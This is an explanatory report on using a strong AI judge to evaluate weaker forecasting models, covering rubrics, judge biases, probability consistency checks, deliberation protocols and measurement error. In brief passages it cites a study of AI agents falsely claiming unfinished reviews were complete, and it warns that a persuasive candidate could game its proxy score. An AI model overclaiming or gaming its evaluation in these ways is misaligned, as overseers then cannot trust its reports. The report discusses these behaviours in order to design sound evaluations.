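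Suppose X meets criteria 1, 2 and 4, Y meets only criterion 4, and Z meets 3 and 4. X wins with three out of four, and the foundation can see that X lost a point because it did not check the charity's figures. *Prosa* (2026) also argues for separate criteria, on the grounds that a single number hides the reasons behind it and that a judge needs more skill to combine everything into one verdict. But the foundation still has to decide how much each criterion is worth. If checking the figures counts three times as much as each other criterion, Z beats X by 4 points to 3.

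The checklist has to be written to suit the question, because a question about basic research needs different criteria from one about malaria. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had a strong model write five to eight weighted criteria for each biomedical question and then kept them fixed. The correlation between judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82, but the researchers did not test whether the scores agreed with those of human experts.

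A shared checklist can make judges agree without making them right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the criteria made judges agree more with each other but not with people. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), three leading judges scored 32 models. Their model rankings had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Sharing only the structure of the scoring criteria restored 62 percent of the total agreement.

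The content of a checklist can matter more than the judge that applies it. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that every judge passed at least 95.8 percent of correct reports when using six handwritten checks, but at most 4.2 percent when using a list generated by a model. Small errors also add up when an answer has to pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5 percent of good answers, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of good answers pass. Scoring answers by the share of checks they pass avoids most of this problem, since good answers would still average 95 percent.

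A judge without a checklist can be too lenient. When the researchers asked a Claude Sonnet judge for an overall verdict, it passed every report that had left out a finding, because its instructions didn't mention completeness. The same thing happens when a checklist omits something important.

Judges can disagree even on narrow criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5 percent of criteria, for a kappa of 0.53. They agreed most about the weakest of three systems (kappa 0.65) and least about the best (kappa 0.40). It may therefore be easier to judge a poor candidate than to choose between two good ones of similar quality.

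The evaluator should assess each criterion in a separate call if the budget allows. When a judge scores several criteria at once, its general impression of the answer influences every score, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Separate calls halved this effect in Sunkavalli's essays. With four criteria, however, they raise the number of calls per candidate from 300 to 1,200.

### Why two score levels are easier than three

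There is also a mathematical argument for yes/no verdicts. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied when an imperfect judge's scores can recover the true ranking of candidates. They assumed unlimited questions, so that chance played no part, and a judge that makes the same kinds of error for every candidate.

If answers are either good or bad, the judge only has to do better than guessing. Suppose it passes 70 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones. A candidate's pass rate then rises linearly with its share of good answers, from 20 percent if none are good to 70 percent if all are. The foundation can therefore rank the candidates by pass rate without knowing either percentage.

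With three levels, a candidate's scores are three shares that add up to 100 percent, so each candidate is a point on a plane instead of a line. The judge's typical scores for bad, middling and good answers form the corners of a triangle around these points. The foundation knows the candidates' points but not the corners. Several triangles can fit around the same points and imply different rankings.

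For example, suppose the evaluator gives two candidates these scores on 100 questions:

| | Score 1 (bad) | Score 2 (middling) | Score 3 (good) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate P | 50 | 40 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Candidate Q | 60 | 10 | 30 | 1.7 |

If every score is right, Q is better. But suppose the evaluator marks half of all middling answers as bad and makes no other mistakes. P's 40 middling scores then represent 80 middling answers, so P has 10 bad, 80 middling and 10 good answers, for a true average of 2.0. Q has 50 bad, 20 middling and 30 good answers, for a true average of 1.8. In this case P is better, although the evaluator's scores are the same. Asking more questions would not help, because both explanations fit the scores equally well. The foundation needs further information, such as how often the evaluator marks middling answers as bad on the anchor questions.

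A two-level scale treats a barely acceptable answer like an excellent one, so the foundation has to choose where to draw the line. The judge's errors may also differ between candidates. If the judge often rejects borderline answers, a candidate whose good answers are mostly borderline will have more of its good answers rejected. Vossler and colleagues allow for one such difference, a judge that treats its own answers differently, but their guarantee of the right ranking then requires at least two judges and four candidates.

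In practice, rankings are often reliable when answers are scored on three or more levels, but sometimes unreliable with only two. The researchers tested five benchmarks, using deliberately imperfect judges on three of them. When they allowed the judges' errors to vary more between candidates, the rankings barely changed on three benchmarks, including two with human ratings on several levels. They changed most on MMLU Pro, where answers were either right or wrong. The usual margins of error, which treat the judge as perfect, were often too narrow. On a set of mathematics problems, 95 percent intervals from a standard method contained a candidate's true rank only 37 percent of the time. The researchers' method, which allows for uncertainty about the judge, raised this to 74 percent.

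### Harshness, hints and typos

When most ratings are high, telling the evaluator to be stricter can spread them out. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton had GPT-OSS-120B rate 400 outputs from each of four models, including itself, for coherence and eight other qualities. With ordinary instructions, the average coherence scores were all between 4.84 and 4.89 out of 5. When Overton asked for a "harsh but fair" evaluation, three of the models scored between 4.31 and 4.50, while GPT-OSS fell from third to last with 3.63. Self-preference cannot explain this fall, since it would have raised GPT-OSS's score. Without human ratings, we cannot tell whether the new ranking was more accurate.

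Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, ran a larger experiment that included human ratings. Six models scored 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5. The human ratings averaged 3.49, while the models averaged 3.35 with neutral instructions and 2.73 with strict ones. The strict instructions raised the models' typical error from 0.64 to 0.97 points and hardly changed their correlation with the human ranking, which went from 0.504 to 0.499. The foundation is therefore better off with more specific criteria than with stricter instructions.

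A strong evaluator may be harsh on weak candidates. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the much weaker Qwen 2.5 7B more than a point below the average of all the judges, but scored each other only 0.71 and 0.23 points below it. This could exaggerate the gap between weak and strong candidates, although the other judges may have scored Qwen too high. Strong judges are also not always strict. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) found that higher-ranked models gave lower scores in a group of 12, but it warns that this does not make the stricter judges more accurate.

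Hints about quality can also affect verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave judges misleading hints about how well AI agents had performed tasks. On file-system tasks, a hint that the work was bad reversed 50 percent of correct verdicts of success, while a hint that it was good reversed only 18 percent of correct verdicts of failure. Negative hints had the larger effect on four of the five sets of tasks. The foundation should therefore not tell the evaluator that it is judging a weaker model.

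Even typos can mislead weak judges. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (September 2026), Ryu, Lee and colleagues showed four judges 3,822 short texts about two people and a possible stereotype. The judges had to decide whether each text supported one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typos, slang and missing punctuation, using rules meant to preserve the meaning. With typos in about 30 percent of words, Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people, and only 2 in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 changed 30 verdicts from "neither" to one of the people and 24 in the opposite direction, a difference well within chance.

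The researchers suggest that a neutral verdict requires the judge to understand the whole text, while a few readable words can be enough to point to a side. They measured verdicts about social bias, so the result may not apply to ratings of quality. The risk appears small for a strong evaluator. The foundation can check this by adding typos to a few answers and judging them again.

### One score or several

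On some questions, careful experts disagree because they value different things. Suppose charity C prevents children's deaths and charity D treats depression. Three members of a panel think C created four times as much value as D, while two think it created half as much. The median ratio is 4, so a candidate that answers 0.5 looks badly wrong, even though two of the five experts gave that answer.

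A single score doesn't show this disagreement, and AI judges can agree with each other even when people are divided. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared how people and AI judges made subjective choices. In one case, seven people split four to three, but six of seven judges from the Qwen family picked the same option. Ignoring such splits can also lead people to choose the wrong evaluator. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the judge chosen by common methods performed 34 percent worse than one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

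The case for a single score is that the foundation eventually has to choose one model. If it reports results under five sets of values, anyone with a favourite candidate can look for the set that puts it first. Some disagreement also comes from misread documents or careless answers, and there is no reason to preserve it. The foundation can separate these errors from differences in values by having the experts agree on the facts, such as how many deaths charity C prevented, before they give their ratios.

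When experts still disagree on a question, the foundation can score each candidate against each group of experts and combine the scores using weights it set before seeing any answers. If the same candidate scores highest against every group, the combined score is enough to choose by. If the top candidate differs between groups, the foundation has to decide which values it wants its adviser to share, and a more capable evaluator cannot make that choice for it.

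## Questioning the weaker model and letting the two deliberate

A finished answer shows what the weaker model concluded, but often not how it got there. The evaluator can find out more by asking follow-up questions, even before any outcome is known. The two models can also deliberate, which can produce a better answer but makes it harder to tell whose judgement the answer reflects.

### Checking whether the probabilities fit together

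Suppose the candidate gives a chain of clinics a 70 percent chance of closing next year and, in a separate session, a 60 percent chance of staying open. As with the inflation question earlier, at least one answer must be wrong, and the foundation can tell this today. The evaluator can write many such checks, based on rules like these:

- *An event and its negation.* Their probabilities add up to 100 percent.
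- *A conjunction and its parts.* If Congress has an 80 percent chance of cutting foreign aid and the clinics have a 70 percent chance of closing, the chance of both must be between 50 and 70 percent.
- *A conditional and its components.* If the chance of a cut is 40 percent, and the clinics would have a 50 percent chance of closing after a cut, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent.

Each question needs a fresh session. Otherwise the candidate can simply subtract its first answer from 100.

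Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The candidate's probabilities serve as market prices. A trader who moves an event's probability from *p* to *p*′ earns ln(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and ln[(1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)] if it doesn't. With the clinics, the trader does best by moving "will close" from 70 to 55.5 percent and "will stay open" from 60 to 44.5 percent:

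| | Profit on "will close" | Profit on "will stay open" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinics close | −0.2321 | 0.3275 | 0.0954 |
| The clinics stay open | 0.3943 | −0.2989 | 0.0954 |

The trader earns about 0.095 whatever happens. In general, if a candidate's answers imply two probabilities *a* and *b* for the same event, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(*ab*) + √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))].

For the clinics, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If *a* and *b* are equal, the profit is zero. The formula also covers the conditional check. If the candidate gives a 35 percent chance of both a cut and a closure, but its other answers imply 20 percent, the profit is 0.029. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at a profit of 0.01, about what results when a model gives an event a 50 percent chance and its negation 60 percent.

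The same gap yields a larger profit near 0 and 100 percent. Answers of 89 and 1 percent also add up to 10 points less than 100, but the profit is 0.057, because the first answer implies an 11 percent chance that the event won't happen and the second a 1 percent chance.

To find out whether consistent models are also accurate, the researchers tested versions of eight models on ten kinds of check. They then compared each model's violations with its Brier score on questions that had resolved. A positive correlation means that the less consistent models forecast worse:

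| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional and its components | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction and its parts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge benchmark, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy much better than the general benchmark did. But the study covered few models, all now old, and part of the correlation arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Because the study compared ten checks, the best one may also have come out ahead partly by chance.

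### Why consistent forecasts can still be wrong

A candidate that answers "50 percent" to everything always passes the negation check. It fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it answers 0.5 for both events happening. This may be one reason that check is more informative. A candidate with a false picture of the world can pass both checks. If it gives a 90 percent chance that Congress cuts aid, an 80 percent chance that the clinics close after a cut, and a 72 percent chance that both happen, its numbers are consistent even if Congress has no plans to cut anything.

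Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's answers with the consistent ones the trader would choose, the model did better on the consistency check they had used, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows why with an election example. A model gives a party a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5 points is also a win by at least 1. Changing both forecasts to 45 percent improves both if the true chances are 50 and 40 percent. If the true chances are 40 and 30 percent, the change makes the first forecast, which was correct, less accurate.

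The researchers tried several remedies for inconsistent forecasts on GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8 percent. A language model without special training made the forecasts fully consistent but 4 percent less accurate. The best remedy was a small model trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on a whole group of related questions. It removed more than 80 percent of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent. Without the reasoning, it improved the score by only 2.7 percent. An evaluator can therefore best use an inconsistency to decide where to ask for reasons.

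Some inconsistency is only run-to-run noise. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) measured this noise by asking Jev, a model built to output probabilities, every question twice. The questions asked whether a label fitted a text and whether it did not, so they were not forecasts. The probabilities for the two answers should add up to 100 percent, but Jev's totals were off by 6.4 points on average, about five times what noise would produce. Qwen3.8-27B's totals were off by 12.2 points when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 29.3 points when the researchers read off how likely "yes" and "no" were to be its next word. The foundation should therefore obtain probabilities from every candidate in the same way. Li, He and Li also cite a study in which GPT-5 passed the negation check almost perfectly, so for newer candidates the conditional check is probably the better use of the budget.

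### Asking for reasons

Other weaknesses show up only when the candidate explains itself. After each forecast, the evaluator could ask:

1. What share of similar cases ended this way, and which cases did you count?
2. If your forecast turns out to be wrong, what will the most likely reason be?
3. Which piece of news would change your forecast most, how likely is it, and what would you forecast with and without it?

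The answer to question 3 allows another consistency check. Suppose the candidate gives the clinics a 40 percent chance of closing. It also gives a 30 percent chance that Congress will cut aid, and puts the chance of closure at 70 percent if that happens and 35 percent if it doesn't. Its forecast should then be 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.35, or 45.5 percent. In the study by Paleka and colleagues, however, this check was a poor guide to accuracy, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11. The foundation should leave it out of the score and use it only to learn what the candidate is relying on.

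There is some indirect evidence for asking why a forecast might be wrong. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for the best single AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6. They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each forecast's written rationale and rank ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were. The table gives the percentage of rationales in which a habit ranked in the top three:

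| Habit | Best forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking how the forecast could be wrong | 37.8 | 9.5 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Considering wildcards (unlikely events that would upset the forecast) | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Comparing with similar cases | 38.9 | 34.1 | 36.5 | 24.4 |

The best forecaster differed from the other agents much more in how it dealt with its own blind spots than in how often it used base rates. But FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* warns that this may not be why it was more accurate. The best forecaster's rationales also had fixed sections for the strongest arguments on each side, which the other agents' rationales lacked. If the foundation gave points for listing possible errors, a developer could earn those points by adding a heading to the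 candidate's instructions.

A bad result is also weak evidence of bad reasoning. Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts, half chosen for their poor scores and half for how far they fell behind the best forecaster. The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24. In some of these, the model relied on a base rate after the process behind it had broken down. In others, it misjudged whether a leader would carry out a threat.

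In one case, Claude gave a 72 percent chance that before the end of 2025 a Nigerian university lecturers' union would declare a strike lasting at least a week. It relied heavily on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, the president had said that the union would meet later to decide when to begin. The best forecaster gave 30 percent, partly because negotiators had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. There was no such strike.

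### Fixed and adaptive follow-ups

An evaluator with a fixed list asks every candidate the same follow-up questions. This makes candidates easy to compare, but a general question such as "Why might you be wrong?" may not uncover the mistake about the union. An *adaptive* evaluator reads the answer before choosing a question, and might ask what the union would lose by carrying out its threat. If the candidate has no answer, the foundation learns that the candidate took the threat at face value.

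If the evaluator adapts its questions to each candidate, one candidate may face harder questions than another, so their answers are no longer comparable. The questions can also give away the answer. A candidate asked "Did you know that five of the seven demands are close to settled?" learns what it missed. "What do you know about the negotiations?" gives away less, but the candidate can still infer that the negotiations matter. Even "Are you sure?" is a hint if the evaluator asks it only after mistakes.

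The foundation can get most of the benefit of both methods by saving the original forecast, then asking the fixed list of questions, and then allowing two adaptive questions. Another model can check that the adaptive questions add no facts beyond those in the original question and the candidate's answers. The candidate's main score is still based on the original forecast, and the follow-ups are used to explain that forecast.

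If the foundation wants to score the adaptive answers as well, it can put every adaptive question to every candidate. With five candidates, 300 questions and two adaptive follow-ups per answer, this raises the number of follow-up answers from 3,000 to 15,000.

### A deliberation protocol

In deliberation the evaluator shares its own reasons, so the candidate will certainly learn something from it. The protocol has to record what each model thought beforehand:

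1. Both models privately write a probability, their reasons and their sources. Software saves these before either model sees the other's.
2. The models exchange reasons and sources, but not probabilities.
3. Each model privately writes a revised probability and names the argument or document that changed its mind.
4. A fresh copy of the candidate reconsiders the original answer without seeing anything from the evaluator.
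5. When the outcome arrives, the foundation scores the original, revised and reconsidered forecasts separately.

Suppose the candidate starts at 0.20 and the evaluator at 0.60. After the exchange both say 0.55, and the event happens.

| | Candidate | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Original Brier score | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Revised forecast | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Revised Brier score | 0.2025 | 0.2025 |

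The candidate's score has improved a lot, but only because its forecast moved towards the evaluator's. The candidate moved 35 points and the evaluator moved 5, closing the 40-point gap between them. If the foundation scored only the revised forecasts, the two models would look equally good. A proxy score would be even more misleading, because it falls from 0.16 to zero, a perfect score, whether or not the event happens.

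The evaluator's worse score doesn't show that revising its forecast was a mistake. If the event had not happened, its score would have improved from 0.36 to 0.30, while the candidate's would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.30. The foundation needs hundreds of questions to learn whether the revisions help on average.

Step 4 shows how much the candidate could have improved by itself. If the fresh copy moved from 0.20 to 0.30, and the change was similar across many questions, about 10 of the candidate's 35 points would have come from thinking again and 25 from the evaluator. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) used a similar control on multiple-choice questions. In all twelve settings, copies of the same model were 1.44 to 4.81 percentage points more accurate when they saw one another's answers than when they saw only their own previous answer.

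### What deliberation can add

Discussion helps the evaluator most when the candidate has information the evaluator lacks, such as local news reports about the clinics. It can also show exactly where the two models disagree. In *AIA Forecaster*, a supervising model reads the reasoning behind several separate forecasts, looks for conflicts and runs searches to settle them. If the evaluator and the candidate disagree only about whether a budget bill has passed, one search may be more useful than another round of argument.

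Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested deliberation on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Groups of three models made separate forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and revised. The researchers scored each group's median forecast by its log loss, which is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better:

| Group | Information | Before | After |
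|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4 percent, while groups of copies did slightly worse. Only the improvement in the top row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017), and the researchers did not adjust for having run four tests. The information they supplied didn't make the models' first forecasts significantly more accurate, so the experiment was a poor test of whether pooling that information helps. The three models were also broadly similar in strength, so the study doesn't show what happens when one is much stronger.

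*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) controlled the information more tightly. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 250 Polymarket questions, using up to 20 saved documents per question. In some versions of the experiment, every copy read all the documents. In others, every copy read the same half, plus a separate portion of the rest.

| Documents | What the copies exchanged | Brier score |
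|---|---|---|
| Divided | Reasons and sources | 0.1647 |
| Divided | Probabilities only | 0.1687 |
| Divided | Nothing | 0.1698 |
| Same for all | Reasons and sources | 0.1649 |
| Same for all | Reasons and probabilities | 0.1815 |

The most obvious design, in which every copy reads everything and sees every copy's probabilities, did worst. Giving every event a 23.2 percent chance, the share of events that happened, would have scored better, at 0.1782. After one round, these copies disagreed about three quarters less and their errors were almost perfectly correlated, so averaging their forecasts no longer cancelled many errors.

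Li, Tao and colleagues credit most of the improvement to dividing the documents among the copies. But on these questions, hiding the copies' probabilities from each other worked just as well. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents gave a Brier score of 0.2212, better than the 0.2426 when all copies read the same documents and exchanged only reasons. With divided documents, discussion improved the score on the first set by only 0.005, which could easily be chance.

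The foundation should give both models the same documents to compare their judgement fairly, but these results show that deliberation works best when the models have different ones. The foundation can do both by scoring the models on shared documents first, then giving each model different extra documents before they deliberate.

### Deference, anchoring and persuasive mistakes

A candidate may adopt the evaluator's view because the evaluator sounds more competent, however good or bad its reasons are. This often makes the candidate more accurate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theory in which similar models that all see one another's answers drift towards their average, so discussion doesn't make them more accurate on average. The theory doesn't apply to a strong evaluator and a weak candidate, because the candidate gains on average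 just by moving towards the evaluator. A large improvement after deliberation can therefore mean that the candidate reasons well about new arguments or that it agrees with whatever it hears.

The foundation can tell these apart by testing the candidate on anchor questions with both good and bad arguments. For each question, it calculates how far the candidate moves towards the argument's conclusion:

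share moved = (revised − original forecast) / (probability argued for − original forecast).

In the example above, the share is 0.35/0.40, or 88 percent. A candidate that moves 80 percent of the way towards good arguments and 75 percent of the way towards bad ones is deferring, whereas one that moves 70 percent and 15 percent respectively is exercising judgement, even though it ends up further from the evaluator when the evaluator is right.

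There is reason to expect the candidate to defer somewhat to the evaluator. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate began and found the contrast described in its title. The AI models in that study were judging a debate, but a candidate weighing the evaluator's arguments faces a similar task.

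*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. Yang and colleagues found that most models' forecasts stayed close to the market's probabilities when the prompt included them. This can be sensible because market prices are often accurate. In deliberation, however, anchoring hides whether the candidate understood the argument or just moved toward the other model's number, which is a further reason to exchange reasons without probabilities. The models should also leave phrases such as "more likely than not" out of their reasons, because these roughly reveal the number.

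The evaluator can be misled too. If it accepts a well-argued mistake from the candidate, both revised forecasts will be wrong and their agreement will look reassuring. The foundation should therefore keep using the evaluator's original forecast for proxy scores. Otherwise, a persuasive candidate could improve its score by changing the forecast it is measured against.

### What carries over from debates before weaker judges

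The best-known experiments on arguing before an AI judge date from 2024 and address the opposite problem, using weaker models to oversee stronger ones. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the models arguing could read. Judges saw either a debate between two models or arguments from a single consultant model, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

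| | AI judges, percent correct | Human judges, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Judges did worse when the consultant was more persuasive but better when both debaters were, because the debater with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with judges that were weaker than the debaters or equally strong. Debate again beat consultancy on every task. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the consultant chose which answer to defend, judges found wrong answers as convincing as right ones.

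Questioning the weaker model resembles consultancy, except that the judge is the stronger model. Neither study tested that case. The finding most likely to carry over is that arguments help when the one making them knows something the judge doesn't. If both models have read the same documents, a strong evaluator may gain nothing from a weaker model's arguments.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this expectation. On code and logic tasks, it found that a critic helped the judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked far less once they had seen a critique. A weak candidate will usually fail the first condition, so its criticism may leave a strong evaluator no better informed and less careful. The study also found that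 one critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one exchange is enough for a first version of the protocol.

The evaluator should also see the disagreement, not just the agreed conclusion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a format in which two models settled their differences step by step before the judge decided. The second format helped the weakest judge by 6.3 percent on average, but made two stronger judges 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. The researchers suggest that strong judges can get useful information from the disagreement. The result comes from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

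Deliberation is most promising when the candidate makes a specific claim that the evaluator can verify. In the earlier malaria example, candidate Z had noticed that charity A counted some nets twice. If Z points this out, the evaluator can check it in the documents and lower its estimated ratio from 3 to 2 without a long study. The foundation should then compare the original answers of all three candidates with the new estimate. Z's answer of 2 now scores best, which is fair because Z gave it before the evaluator had said anything.

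## Measuring and correcting the evaluator's errors

Even an evaluator that passed every check in advance will make both random and systematic errors. The foundation needs to know how large each kind is and how much it would cost to reduce.

### How often a verdict changes

In June 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured random error by having two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority, but the rate varied widely. About 30 percent of pairs got the same verdict every time, while for 28 percent, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority.

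A single verdict matched the majority verdict of all 50 trials 86.6 percent of the time. A vote over three trials matched it about 90 percent of the time, and a vote over 11 trials matched it 95 percent of the time. On the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90 percent took 15 trials, and 50 trials were not enough to reach 95 percent. These figures measure only how well a few trials recover the judge's majority verdict, which can be wrong.

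Both judges are small and much older than today's best models, and the pairs were deliberately close in quality. The order of the two answers also varied between trials, so it may have caused some of the changes in verdict. Setting the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero cut the share of minority verdicts to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

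A newer judge was far more consistent on a different task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read reports by AI agents that had not finished a review and decided whether each report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed the review was complete. The researchers repeated 774 of these verdicts eight times. All eight agreed in 91.1 percent of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. Sorting reports into three categories is probably easier than choosing between two nearly equal answers, so the better model may explain only part of the improvement. In 43 of the 69 cases with any disagreement, the verdicts differed on whether the report had left out the gap or falsely claimed the review was complete. The foundation can therefore use repeated verdicts to find which of its criteria are too vague.

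Swapping the two answers can change far more verdicts than random error does, as Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Verdicts that match the judge's own majority (%) | Verdicts that change when the answers swap places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9 | 3.5 |

### More repeats or more questions

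A candidate's average score varies by chance for two reasons. Its answers are better on some questions than on others, and the evaluator's verdict on the same answer varies between runs. If the foundation asks *n* questions and collects *k* verdicts on each answer, the variance of the average is

(between-question variance + repeat variance / *k*) / *n*.

Suppose the between-question variance is 0.16 and the repeat variance is 0.09. The standard error, which is the square root of the result, is the typical size of the chance variation:

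| Questions | Verdicts per question | Total verdicts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 9 | 900 | 0.041 |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 0.017 |

Repeats reduce only the repeat variance, so the standard error for 100 questions could not fall below 0.040 however many repeats were run. Adding new questions reduces both parts of the variance.

However, a new question costs more than another verdict, because someone has to write it and the candidate has to answer it. For a fixed budget, the best number of verdicts per question is

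√[(repeat variance / between-question variance) × (cost of a question / cost of a verdict)].

With the variances above, three verdicts per question are best if a question costs 16 times as much as a verdict. If they cost the same, the formula gives 0.75, so one verdict is enough.

The foundation's 300 subjective questions are already written. One verdict per question gives a standard error of 0.029, three give 0.025 and nine give 0.024, so there is little reason to collect more than three.

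Repeating the verdicts helps more when the foundation compares two candidates on the same questions. A question that is hard for both lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. Suppose the remaining between-question variance of the difference is 0.08, and the two candidates' repeat variances add up to 0.18. The standard error of the difference is then 0.029 with one verdict per answer, 0.022 with three and 0.018 with nine.

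### Panels of judges

The foundation could also average the verdicts of several judges. If every judge's errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*, a panel of *m* judges leaves

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*m*

of one judge's error variance. Five judges with independent errors would leave 20 percent. With a correlation of 0.4, they leave 52 percent, and even an unlimited number of judges would leave 40.

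A panel can consist of repeated runs of one model. In July 2026, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*) tested such panels on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. Here an error is a verdict that differs from the correct one, so a high correlation between the errors of different runs means that a judge that gets a pair wrong once nearly always gets it wrong again. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. By the formula, five votes leave 96 to 98 percent of a single vote's error variance for Qwen3 and 73 to 76 percent for MiniMax.

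Across all the single-model panels, predictions of accuracy that assumed independent votes were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for correlation were off by 0.8. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, is a poor test of voting because it was wrong more often than right. Its accuracy rose from 46.3 to 48.2 percent with five votes instead of one, whereas five independent votes would have lowered it to about 43 percent.

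Mixing models from different developers helps, but their errors are still correlated, which limits the benefit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families answer questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the questions. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

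The best single judge clearly beat the panel on two of Kohli's three datasets, by 84.2 to 77.7 percent and by 91.2 to 88.7 percent, and matched it on the third. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations beat each of its members, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

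A panel is probably more useful when its members are about equally capable. The foundation picked its evaluator because it was the strongest model available, so giving weaker models an equal vote could make the verdicts worse. If the foundation has two or three strong models from different developers and can't tell which is best, a small panel is a reasonable choice.

### Spotting doubtful verdicts

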